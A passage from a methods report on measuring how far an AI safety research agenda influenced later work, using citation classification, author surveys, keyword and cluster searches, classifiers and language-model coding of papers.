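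The higher score is misleading for this purpose. Cohan and colleagues got down to three categories by treating motivation, extension and future work as kinds of background. An evaluator using their scheme would put a paper that took its whole subject from an agenda in the same category as one that mentioned the agenda in passing. The six-function version keeps motivation separate, but its test set contained just seven motivation citations, of which the best model found two. The model labelled one that began "Our work is inspired by" as a use.

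### Language models as coders

Large language models can now classify citations by intent without special training, but they apply whatever scheme their instructions contain. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), the instructions for one of the tests define background to include the "importance of the problem in the field", which is what many people cite an agenda for. The instructions also forbid any explanation. An agenda study should instead require the model to quote the passage that justifies its label, so that a person can check it.

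The amount of text the model receives also matters. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) gave a model the citing sentence, its neighbours, the section heading and the citing paper's title, and asked it to label the citation as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. The model's labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) had mixed success with an older classifier and also tried rules such as treating every citation in an introduction as background. It then used models that received the full paper to classify citations as background, uses or extends. Providing the full paper should help with cases like the ImageNet one, and it costs little for a few thousand papers.

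The most suitable scheme comes from *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026), a study of how well a researcher's past publications predict the literature behind their next paper. Three of its six citation roles count as "generative", meaning that the citing paper builds on the cited work: theoretical foundation, method extension and generative motivation. Generative motivation means that a gap, limitation or suggestion in the cited work prompted the citing paper. The other three roles are contrast, tool and background. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.715 on the individual roles.

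The table shows how each scheme would classify a paper that took up a problem because an agenda had raised it. The accuracy figures come from different tasks and datasets, so they cannot be used to rank the schemes.

| Scheme | Categories | Reported accuracy | Likely label for that paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valenzuela and colleagues | Related work, comparison, using, extending | 65% precision at 90% recall for using and extending together | Related work, unless it also uses or extends a proposed method |
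| Jurgens and colleagues | Background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, future | Macro F1 of 0.53 | Motivation |
| Cohan and colleagues | Background, method, result comparison | Macro F1 of 0.84 | Background |
| *Citing Less Critically* | Supporting, contrasting, mentioning | Kappa of 0.60 with the human majority | Supporting, along with papers that merely agree |
| Pandey and colleagues | Three generative roles and three others | 63% precision at 93% recall for the generative roles together | Generative motivation |

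Three labels are enough for coding papers that cite an agenda: builds on a listed problem, criticises the agenda, or mentions it. For the first label, coders should record the codebook row and quote the passage that ties the paper's own research question to the problem. A paper often cites the same work several times for different reasons, so coders should read every passage that cites the agenda and give the paper the strongest label any passage supports.

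### A worked example

Suppose a cleaned list contains 3,000 citing papers, and the evaluator draws 150 of them at random. Two coders read all the citing passages, settle their disagreements and find that 18 papers, or 12% of the sample, build on a listed problem.

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a share is small, gives the range of values for the whole list that fit the sample reasonably well:

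[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12, n = 150 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 18%, or about 230 to 545 of the 3,000 papers on the full list.

The sample is too small to say much about single problems. If 6 of the 18 papers concern reward hacking, the estimate for that problem is 4%, with an interval of about 2% to 8%. A problem with 3 papers in the sample could easily have as many as reward hacking in the full list. To compare problems, the evaluator needs to either draw a larger sample or use a classifier to flag likely papers and then hand-check random samples of both flagged and unflagged papers.

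The interval also covers only sampling error. If a strict coder would have accepted 12 of the 150 papers and a lenient one 25, the estimate could range from 8% to 17% before accounting for sampling error. The evaluator should report both figures.

### Asking the authors

Reading the text shows how authors present a debt to earlier work. Two large surveys asked them about the debt itself.

Teplitskiy and colleagues ranked articles from 2000, 2005 and 2010 in 15 fields by number of citations and sampled from every level. They then found papers that had cited these articles in 2015, emailed 63,049 of the corresponding authors, and asked each to rate how much two of their references had influenced the research choices in their paper. The scale ran from 1, where the paper would have been very similar without the reference, to 5, where the reference had motivated the entire project. Some people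 give higher ratings than others, so asking about two references let the researchers compare answers from the same person.

In the survey, 9,380 authors rated 17,154 references. They reported minor or very minor influence for 54% of them. The most common answer was that the reference had affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion.

The survey found that references with more citations were more likely to have had a major influence on the papers citing them. The estimated chance of a major influence (4 or 5 on the scale) was 6.2% for a reference with one citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. If the 2016 agenda followed the same pattern, roughly 570 to 750 of its 3,661 citations would reflect a major influence. This is only a rough guess, because the survey sampled research articles in general, not agendas, and its 15 fields included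 electrical engineering and telecommunications but not machine learning.

Authors had discovered about 58% of the references before or early in the project, and they rated these as more influential than those they found later. The later references came more often from database searches. That fits the idea that authors first choose a problem and then look for citations to justify it.

Pandey and colleagues invited corresponding authors of papers in 57 journals to name the earlier works that had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method. The invitation listed up to eight works from the paper's references, and authors could name others. The researchers received replies about 2,295 papers from 12,681 delivered invitations.

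They then compared the answers with the text of the papers. They had citing passages for 1,640 of the works that authors had named, and their classifier labelled only 124 of these (7.6%) as works that the paper described building on. It gave the same label to 1.8% of the other works in the same reference lists, about a quarter of the rate for named works. The text therefore contains some signal of influence, but most of the influence that authors report doesn't show up in it.

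### Why the text and the authors disagree

Classifier errors explain little of the gap. Two annotators checked 40 of the named works that the classifier had not labelled as built on, and found no available passage that built on them. With a sample this small, the true rate of missed labels could still be as high as 8.8%, but even then only about 16% of the named works would have carried the label. The annotators also confirmed only 17 of 27 passages that the classifier had labelled as building on a work, and correcting errors of that kind would widen the gap.

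The main reason is probably that the two methods measure different things. The survey covers how the research was planned, whereas the citing sentence shows how the finished paper uses the agenda. An author whose project began with an agenda may write only that reward hacking is a known problem and cite the agenda for it, since journals do not ask how the idea arose. A reader could reasonably classify that citation as background, even though the author could just as reasonably call the agenda decisive.

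Pandey and colleagues had no usable citing passage for 2,452 of the 4,181 works that authors named, or 59%. They rightly excluded these from the 7.6% figure, because a missing passage is not evidence of weak influence. Anyone evaluating an agenda should do the same and report how many papers had no readable text.

Authors' answers also contain errors. People who reply to such surveys may differ from those who don't, and a shortlist can remind respondents of works they would otherwise have left out. They may also misremember, or prefer to name a respectable source. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 55% of the papers used for evaluation came from the life sciences and only 4% from computer science and mathematics, where writing habits may differ.

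For this reason, the 7.6% does not work as a conversion rate. It is the share of influential works that carry the label, and scaling up from the labels would also require the share of labelled papers whose authors were influenced. In the worked example, dividing the 18 papers by 0.076 would give 237 influenced papers, more than the 150 in the sample.

An agenda study can instead run its own small survey, with questions adapted from both of these. It should first ask an open question about which works, talks or conversations led to the project, and only then name the agenda and ask when the respondent first read it. Someone who found the agenda while drafting the manuscript did not choose the problem because of it, even if the introduction cites it warmly. The survey should also include authors who worked on a listed problem without citing the agenda. It should leave out the agenda's citation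 count, because Teplitskiy and colleagues found in a randomised test that showing people a low count made them think less of a paper.

### Ritual, critical and missing citations

Ritual citations, which authors include because papers on the subject usually do, can suggest influence where there was little. They typically appear in an introduction, in a string of references after a sentence about the importance of AI safety. Jurgens and colleagues found that background citations were concentrated in introductions and related-work sections. Coders should not discard every citation in these sections, because authors also use introductions to explain where their question came from. Instead, coders should look for a sentence that connects the agenda to what the paper goes on to do.

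Critical citations are harder to classify. A paper that rejects an agenda's approach adds as much to a citation count as one that adopts it. Jurgens and colleagues left outright criticism out of their scheme because it is rare, and they also noted that authors tend to mix criticism with praise. But a single critical paper may engage with an agenda more closely than dozens of friendly ones.

Raji and Dobbe took three of the 2016 problems and set each beside real cases:

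- **Safe exploration**: An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and the driver of a Tesla died in a crash in 2016 while using its Autopilot. In the Uber case managers could have monitored the vehicle operators but rarely did so, and investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla case they pointed to the driver's overreliance on automation.
- **Negative side effects**: Netflix released private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations, which led to a lawsuit. Here the people who controlled the system gained from something that harmed others.
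- **Scalable oversight**: IBM's Watson system for cancer care learned from medical guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept patient records out of reach. A cancer centre invested $62 million in it and ended the project before any physician trusted the tool with patients.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that the agenda's definitions put too much weight on the designer's intentions and too little on organisations, users and the people who bear the harm. The Uber case supports this well, because a means of oversight existed and people failed to use it. But they chose cases to fit each problem, so the cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. The Netflix example also stretches the definition of a side effect, since the company released the records on purpose.

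For an evaluator, the paper is evidence that the agenda influenced debate, since its title, structure and argument all depend on the 2016 text. But it doesn't propose or test any of the remedies the agenda lists, so counting it as ordinary uptake would be misleading. The schemes above would label it variously as "contrast", "background" and perhaps "generative motivation". Its first citation of the agenda is routine, in a list of research communities that had begun to study safety, so a coder who stopped there would have called it ritual. The separate label for criticism lets evaluators identify such papers without adding them to the total for any listed problem.

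Missing citations lead to the opposite error. Once an idea is familiar enough, people stop citing its source, which sociologists of science call obliteration by incorporation. The more thoroughly a field absorbs an agenda's vocabulary, the more a citation count will understate the agenda's influence. Influential works also go uncited for other reasons. Pandey and colleagues examined 313 papers with complete reference lists and found that 10.6% of the works authors had named as inspirations were missing from those lists. The recent tests of "collateral damage" that don't cite the 2016 paper may reflect forgotten origins or independent discovery, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

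Searching for names instead of references recovers some of these papers. Valenzuela and colleagues extracted short descriptions of each cited work and looked for sentences that used them without a citation. Of 119 descriptions they checked, 97% were relevant but only 39% were complete and unambiguous, and the method added little to their classifier. Searching for an agenda's terms would also produce ambiguous matches, since "side effects" appears in many papers about medicines. "Reward hacking" is more distinctive, but a match still shows only that the authors know the term.

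A better approach is to estimate how much the citation list misses by drawing a random sample of papers on a listed problem, found without using citations, and checking how many cite the agenda. If 40 of 100 do, the citation list covers roughly 40% of the work on that problem. Repeating the check for different years shows whether coverage is falling. If it is, a decline in citations may only mean that the agenda's ideas have become common knowledge.

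## Measuring topics by keywords, citation clusters and language models

A citation search finds only the papers that cite an agenda. An evaluator can instead count every paper on the agenda's topic, including those whose authors had never heard of the agenda. This comes closer to measuring uptake, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator decides which papers are on the topic.

Researchers have counted AI safety papers in three main ways: by searching for keywords and following citation links, by training a classifier on labelled examples, and by using a language model to assess each abstract. Their estimates of safety's share of AI research range from under 1% to over 8%.

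### Searching for words

The simplest keyword search uses the field's own name. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. This method misses any paper on reward hacking that uses neither phrase in those fields. It can also exaggerate growth if researchers start using the name for work they were already doing. About 82% of the 608 publications came from the last five years, but the count doesn't separate new work from relabelled work.

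Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched much more broadly, combining terms for AI with the word stems "safe", "robust" and "align" and words for stages in a system's life. This search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added another 117. After reading them, they kept 383. The largest group of these concerned noise and outliers in data, which is very different from most of the problems in the agendas. They also searched mainly peer-reviewed work, so they missed many of the preprints and forum posts where safety research first appears.

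Neither search gives a figure for a single listed problem. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, came closer by writing a separate query for each of about a dozen topics. For reward hacking, they accepted "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", as long as "AI" also appeared. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. That percentage measures precision, and a narrow query can reach it while missing most of the relevant work. They could not find a usable query for verifiability and had none for side effects or scalable oversight.

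### From keywords to citation clusters

Citation links can recover papers that use different words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by their citations. They went through four steps:

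1. They chose three categories of safety research (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) and drew up 25 search terms from three documents.
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the terms and at least half were AI papers. This left 42 clusters.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and health records. This left 13.
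4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped those where under 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

| Category | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, corrupted training data and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
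| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making neural networks easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
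| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates each because Toner and Acharya's tables disagree. The difference between 62% and 59% is trivial, but the difference between 81% and 56% matters because they chose sample sizes to give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They don't explain in the text which figure is right.

Using the higher or lower estimates barely changes the total number of relevant papers. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevant share gives about 12,700 with the higher estimates and 12,400 with the lower ones. The list of clusters also stays the same, because the higher and lower estimates both clear the 40% threshold. But the relevant share of the reward-learning clusters falls from 72% to 63%, so comparisons between reward learning and the other categories should give both shares.

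The 40% threshold also excludes some relevant work. All five clusters that failed it had been candidates for interpretability. By Toner and Acharya's estimates, these clusters contained about 530 relevant papers, or 11% of the relevant papers in all the shortlisted interpretability clusters.

A more serious limitation for an agenda study is that this method can miss a problem whose papers are scattered. Suppose 60 papers on reward hacking sit in a cluster of 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning. They make up only 3% of the cluster, so the cluster fails the 5% test unless enough of its other papers use the search terms. Toner and Acharya gave a similar warning about reward learning. "Safe exploration" was one of their search terms, yet none of the three robustness clusters centred on it. Lack of research can't explain this, since safe exploration already had a large literature in 2016.

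"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fell outside all eight clusters. It was in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, which failed the second step because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of the papers relevant and described the cluster only in an appendix. "Concrete Problems" was the cluster's second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

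This placement is weak evidence against the agenda's influence on technical work, because a paper's cluster reflects its strongest citation links, and papers in other clusters may still cite it often. But an evaluator who started from the agenda's own cluster would count a lot of philosophy and futurism and miss most of the research on robustness and reward learning.

A cluster's growth can also be wrongly credited to an agenda. The robustness clusters held almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017, a year after the agenda. But their two most cited papers, which introduced adversarial examples, date from 2014 and 2015, and slow growth had already begun around 2015.

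Clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya listed the closest matches in the new map. Saving the list of papers as well as the cluster numbers makes a count easier to repeat.

### A trained classifier

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) took a different approach for its Research Almanac. According to ETO, staff wrote a definition of AI safety research and used it to label a set of articles. They then wrote simple rules to predict those labels, based mostly on keywords but also on features such as publication year. They kept the rules that reached at least 74% precision, used them to label a much larger set automatically, and trained a classifier on those labeled articles. They then ran the classifier on all the English-language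 AI articles in their collection.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The annual number grew by 312% over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

A newer edition from ETO, covering 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation (21% of the total) and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one (12%). Dividing each count by its share suggests a total of about 56,000 safety articles.

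The two editions should not be read as a trend. In the older one, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The newer edition has fewer American articles, even though it covers 2024 instead of 2018 and shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. A real decline could hardly produce that pattern, so the cause is more likely a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision to its records of authors' affiliations.

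The Almanac defines AI safety research broadly, including work on bias, explainability, distribution shift and many kinds of interaction between people and AI. It normally leaves out research agendas and studies of the safety field, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would therefore probably not count. Leaving out agendas suits a study of uptake, which measures the responses to an agenda. But the rule about reframing could also exclude critical responses such as Raji and Dobbe's.

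The classifier makes mistakes, and the 74% figure can't be used to correct for them because it is the minimum precision of the individual rules. The correction described earlier (number flagged × precision / recall) requires the precision and recall of the finished classifier. It can raise or lower the count. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports both rates for some other topics. Its cybersecurity classifier flagged 507,828 publications with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, so the corrected count is about 542,000. Its classifier for the development of large language models flagged 58,764 with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0, so the corrected count is about 52,000.

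An evaluator can rerun the safety count without building a classifier. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes a free dataset, updated monthly, that labels works as AI safety or not. Combining it with a list of papers that cite an agenda would show how many of them the classifier labels as safety research. The safety classifier runs only on works that an earlier classifier has identified as AI, and the entries for other works are blank. A blank should count as "not tested", because the first classifier also makes mistakes.

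### A language model that reads each abstract

In a 2026 study, researchers had the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, since 2019. There were 55,794 papers. The model put each in one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems
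- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. This probably has little effect on the share, since the share was similar at all three conferences, but the number of papers can't be compared with a full year's. The 2019 figure is more sensitive to errors because it comes from just nine papers. If the model had missed another nine, the starting share would double and the growth, which the researchers put at roughly 25-fold, would be halved.

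The boundaries between classes also matter, because a paper on explaining a model's decisions could go under safety or explainability, and interpretability was the largest safety topic in the study. The researchers acknowledged that these boundaries were fuzzy. They published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check a sample. The model also rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to each paper, so an evaluator could recalculate the trend using only the papers that scored high.

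The study covers only accepted conference papers. It leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, so it is a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

Having a language model read every abstract in a very large collection takes a lot of computation. Searching by keyword first and giving the model only the matches takes less. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They narrowed these to 11,831 using safety and ethics keywords, then to 6,442 using a language model.

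In a test on 225 papers with known labels, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the other papers. With error rates like these, keywords alone can't reliably count a rare topic. If 50 papers in every 1,000 concern safety, the search would find 45 of them along with 392 others. The filter applied to the whole collection must have been more selective than the test suggests, because it let through only 12% of the papers. One possible reason for the difference is that the test counted ethics papers that matched a safety keyword as errors.

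The second stage can remove false matches but can't recover papers that the keywords missed. The final recall therefore can't exceed 91%, and even that limit is probably too high, because Roytburg and Miller took their test papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. Those papers were especially likely to contain them.

Roytburg and Miller checked the model's judgement against two human annotators. They reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators on 120 decisions, and 0.91 and 0.94 between each annotator and the model. But the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions, which is 92.5%, and the other two figures also match raw percentages of agreement. The true kappas would be lower.

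Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gave a model the harder task of reading full papers on safety and ethics and scoring how far each engaged with the other field and integrated its ideas. They also scored 272 papers themselves, and the initial kappas were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if convinced, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. This review may well have corrected some human mistakes, but an agenda study should report the earlier kappas because the later ones no longer come from independent judgements.

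### Why the shares differ

| Method | Papers covered | Years | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and clusters (Toner and Acharya) | About 1.9 million papers in AI clusters | All years up to the 2021 map | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| Trained classifier (ETO) | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | A broad definition that includes bias | About 45,000 | About 2% |
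| Language model (the 2026 study) | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | Misalignment and risks from advanced systems | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The Almanac's share is about half the conference study's, even though its definition is much broader, because the two studies cover different papers and years. The Almanac's 2% implies a total of more than two million AI articles, many of which apply AI to other fields. The conference study covers a small part of the literature, in which new methods and work from leading laboratories are far more common.

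The choice of years has a large effect too. In the conference study, 999 of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2026. Without that year, the overall share would be about 3%. Toner and Acharya's share covers many years when hardly anyone published on these topics, and their method misses relevant papers scattered across other clusters.

The number of papers counted under a topic still depends heavily on how the topic is defined. One of Toner and Acharya's clusters held 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, while the conference study placed only 298 papers under adversarial robustness. A fair comparison would apply both definitions to the same papers. An evaluator could do this by looking up the conference papers in the OpenAlex overlay and checking which ones the two methods classify differently.

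As with citations, the best denominator for a listed problem is usually all AI papers from the same venues and years.

### Circular keyword lists

A search tends to find the topics its designers already had in mind. Toner and Acharya took their categories from a 2018 post by the AI laboratory DeepMind and the example topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They took search terms from these sources and from a literature review. This was reasonable for an exploratory map, and they warned that the results depended on the keywords. Choosing terms this way would be a serious flaw in a study of whether Open Philanthropy's list had any effect. Researchers it funded might describe their work in its terms, so the search would be more likely to find their work than equally good work on problems the funder had not named. The listed problems would appear to have attracted more research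 even if the list had changed only how researchers described their work.

Later studies are circular in a similar way. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from surveys that consider the 2016 agenda's five problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers identified in earlier publications, including the 2016 agenda and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Both collections suit their original purpose of comparing safety with ethics. But using either to test whether the 2016 agenda attracted research would mean looking mainly where its supporters were already known to be.

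Dropping common terms creates the opposite bias. DeepMind's description of robustness mentioned distributional shift, but Toner and Acharya left the phrase out because researchers use it across much of machine learning, and it would have brought in many irrelevant papers. That omission can make a problem from the 2016 agenda look neglected because its name is widely used. In an agenda study, it is better to keep the common term and have a person or a language model check the matches against the codebook.

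Comparison problems help with circularity only if the evaluator searches for them as thoroughly as for the agenda's own problems. If the evaluator collects 15 names for reward hacking and two for a problem that no agenda listed, reward hacking will seem to have drawn more work. The evaluator should do the same number of rounds of reading papers and adding new terms for each problem. The starting terms should come from a textbook or from papers that predate the agenda, where these exist.

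### Term drift

A keyword list also goes out of date. The three published lists below show how the search terms for the five problems of 2016 changed in only five years.

| Problem in 2016 | Juric and colleagues, 2020 | Toner and Acharya, 2022 | Roytburg and Miller, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | No direct term | No direct term | No direct term |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking, wireheading, reward tampering, reward gaming | Wireheading, specification gaming | Reward hacking, specification gaming, Goodhart's law |
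| Scalable oversight | No direct term | Scalable supervision, human feedback | Scalable oversight, process supervision, human feedback |
| Safe exploration | Safe exploration | Safe exploration | No direct term |
| Distributional shift | Distributional shift | Dropped as too common | Distributional shift, out-of-distribution |

No term in the table appears in all three lists. Some of the differences come from the researchers' choices rather than from changes in the field. For example, Roytburg and Miller reported using 114 safety keywords but printed only about 80, so "safe exploration" may have been among the rest. Even so, each list would give a different history of the five problems if an evaluator applied it to the whole decade.

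Drift can make a growing topic appear to shrink. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected work on AI alignment, including forum posts, and sorted it into five clusters using text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The number of preprints appeared to fall after 2019 because the collection was missing papers. The researchers used a classifier to find them. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it would score a randomly chosen relevant paper above a randomly chosen irrelevant one 75% of the time. This is accurate enough to suggest papers for someone to read, but not to count papers without checking them.

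A simple correction is to estimate recall separately for each period. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on a problem every year, and the share using its original name falls from 80% to 40%. A search for that name would find 80 papers at first and 40 later. Dividing each count by that year's recall gives 100 both times. Applying one average recall to the whole period would still show a false decline.

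Recall is hard to measure for a rare topic. Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 20,000 papers, and an evaluator estimates from a hand-checked sample that 600 of them are relevant. The evaluator then reads 500 of the 19,000 unflagged papers and finds two relevant ones. The best estimate is that the search missed 76 relevant papers in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 21 to 275. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 97%, even if the figure of 600 is exact.

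Reading more unflagged papers at random would narrow this range slowly, and dividing them into groups first is more efficient. Papers that cite several flagged papers, or that a language model classifies as borderline, are more likely to be relevant, so the evaluator should read a larger share of them. The evaluator must still read a smaller random sample of the rest, because work under a new name may have no obvious connection to the papers already found. The evaluator must then scale each group's result up to that group's full size, or the heavily sampled group will inflate the estimate.

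## Matching listed problems to later papers

A topic count can show that research on side effects is growing, but not whether anyone did the specific work suggested in the 2016 agenda. To find that out, an evaluator has to take each listed problem and look for later papers that report the suggested work, whether or not they cite the agenda.

*Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* matches statements about future work to later papers on a large scale. The researchers collected 72,070 such statements from 23,113 language-processing papers, published between 1979 and 2025 at three conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and in one journal (TACL). These statements are usually narrower than the problems in an agenda, but the method can be applied to agendas with some changes.

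### From statement to verdict

The study had five steps:

1. A language model read each paper's conclusion and future-work section, or the last 800 tokens (word fragments) if it could not find either. It picked out sentences proposing specific work and sorted them into four types.
2. The researchers gathered later papers that cited the source paper. They matched references by title and required 80% overlap in wording, because lower thresholds confused papers with similar titles.
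3. A second search ignored citations and looked for later papers with similar abstracts.
4. The model judged whether each candidate did what the statement asked, and answered "yes", "partial" or "no".
5. Two people who had not worked on the paper checked a sample of 200 statements.

The second search gave each later paper a score:

s = 0.7 × semantic similarity + 0.3 × keyword similarity

The semantic part compares text embeddings. The keyword part, BM25, scores papers higher when they share words with the statement, especially rare ones. The researchers kept papers with a score of at least 0.45 and sent at most five per statement to the judge. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a paper that shares no words with the statement needs a semantic similarity of about 0.64 to pass, while one with a perfect keyword score needs only 0.21. The search can find work that uses new terms for a problem, but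 only if the content is very similar.

Each query combined a statement with the abstract of its source paper, because a sentence such as "we leave this to future work" alone contains no topic to search for.

A single "yes" or "partial" was enough for a statement to count as addressed.

### What the study found

By this standard, later papers addressed 36,017 of the statements, or 50.0%. The rate depended on what kind of work the statement proposed.

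| Type of statement | Number | Addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Application: use the method or data in a practical setting | 4,096 | 65.8% |
| Extension: try it on new data, languages or tasks | 21,800 | 53.8% |
| New direction: start a different line of research | 10,643 | 53.7% |
| Limitation fix: repair a weakness of the paper | 35,529 | 44.7% |

The researchers suggest that applications describe concrete tasks that others can take on, while limitations may reflect harder technical problems. Applications may also be easier for a judge to recognise in an abstract. Either way, an evaluator who compares two agendas should check whether one lists more applications than the other.

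Defence against adversarial attacks, the theme closest to AI safety, had the lowest follow-up rate of the 14 themes, at 37.3%. This doesn't show that researchers neglected it, because all the follow-up papers came from the same four venues, and a lot of work on adversarial attacks appears at machine learning and security conferences instead. Even among the four venues, 68% of the follow-ups appeared in a different venue from the original statement of the problem.

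The median delay was two years, but the longer delays look odd. Only 2.9% of follow-ups came six to ten years after the statement, while 18.3% came more than ten years after it. Besides wrong publication dates, the text search may be a cause, because it takes the most similar papers from any later year, and recent years have far more papers. A statement from 2005 could easily match a 2023 paper on the same general subject.

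Only 5.3% of the addressed statements had a follow-up by one of the original authors. The researchers call this a lower bound because they compared names as printed. False matches also lower the figure, since a paper matched by mistake will rarely share an author with the source. If 27% of the matches were false and none of them shared an author, the figure among genuine matches would be 5.3 / 0.73, or about 7.3%. The figure also omits follow-ups that the original authors published in other venues.

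The author rankings have another problem. The eight authors credited with addressing the most statements by other people have between 1,031 and 1,206 each, even though one of them wrote 8 papers and another 315. Totals this similar would make sense if all eight had written one paper together and the judge had matched it to about a thousand statements. The venue totals also fit this explanation, since TACL papers are credited with about 12 statements each, compared with about 1.2 for ACL papers.

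A thousand false matches would be less than 3% of the study's total. But in a smaller study of 30 listed problems, one paper falsely matched to every problem could make all of them look addressed. Surveys and other agendas are the most likely to be matched this way because they touch on almost everything. An evaluator should sort the matched papers by how many problems each was matched to, and reread those at the top.

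### Correcting the 50%

The two annotators checked four groups of 50 statements. The table shows how many in each group they considered addressed. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.38).

| Judge's verdict | Stricter annotator | More lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed, high confidence | 78% | 90% |
| Addressed, lower confidence | 68% | 68% |
| Not addressed, but a near-miss | 0% | 46% |
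| Not addressed | 2% | 2% |

The stricter annotator confirmed 73 of the 100 statements that the judge had marked as addressed, so precision was 73%. The researchers multiplied 50.0% by 0.73 to get a conservative estimate of about 37%.

This removes the judge's false matches but doesn't add back the follow-ups it missed. The full correction is

true rate = a × P + (1 − a) × m

where a is the share of statements the judge marked as addressed, P is the precision, and m is the share of the remaining statements that a person would accept. The 37% estimate assumes that m is zero. For the stricter annotator this hardly matters, because m is at most 2% and the result stays below 38%. For the more lenient one, P is 79% and m could be anywhere from 2% to 46%, depending on how many of the rejected statements were near-misses. The true rate would then be between about 41% and 63%, so it could be higher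 than the original 50%.

The precision is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 81% from a sample of 100 matches. That would put the conservative estimate between 32% and 40%. The sample contained equal numbers of high-confidence and lower-confidence matches, so the precision will be different in the full collection if one kind is more common there.

Neither annotator could correct for papers the search missed. About a third of the statements counted as unaddressed had no candidate paper. Excluding them raises the share of statements the judge counts as addressed from 50% to 60%. The search also missed follow-ups in other venues.

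Counting "partial" verdicts moves the rate in the opposite direction. The researchers counted papers that continued the topic in some way, even if they didn't do the specific thing requested. This is reasonable for studying how a field moves, but an agenda study should count "yes" verdicts separately, since a paper on a neighbouring question may have nothing to do with the listed problem.

### Adapting the method to an agenda

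An agenda study can skip the extraction step because its codebook already lists the problems. The query for each codebook row should combine the row's description with the agenda's paragraph on that problem. The agenda's abstract would be a poor substitute for that paragraph. The abstract of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for example, names all five problems, so every query would also return papers on the other four.

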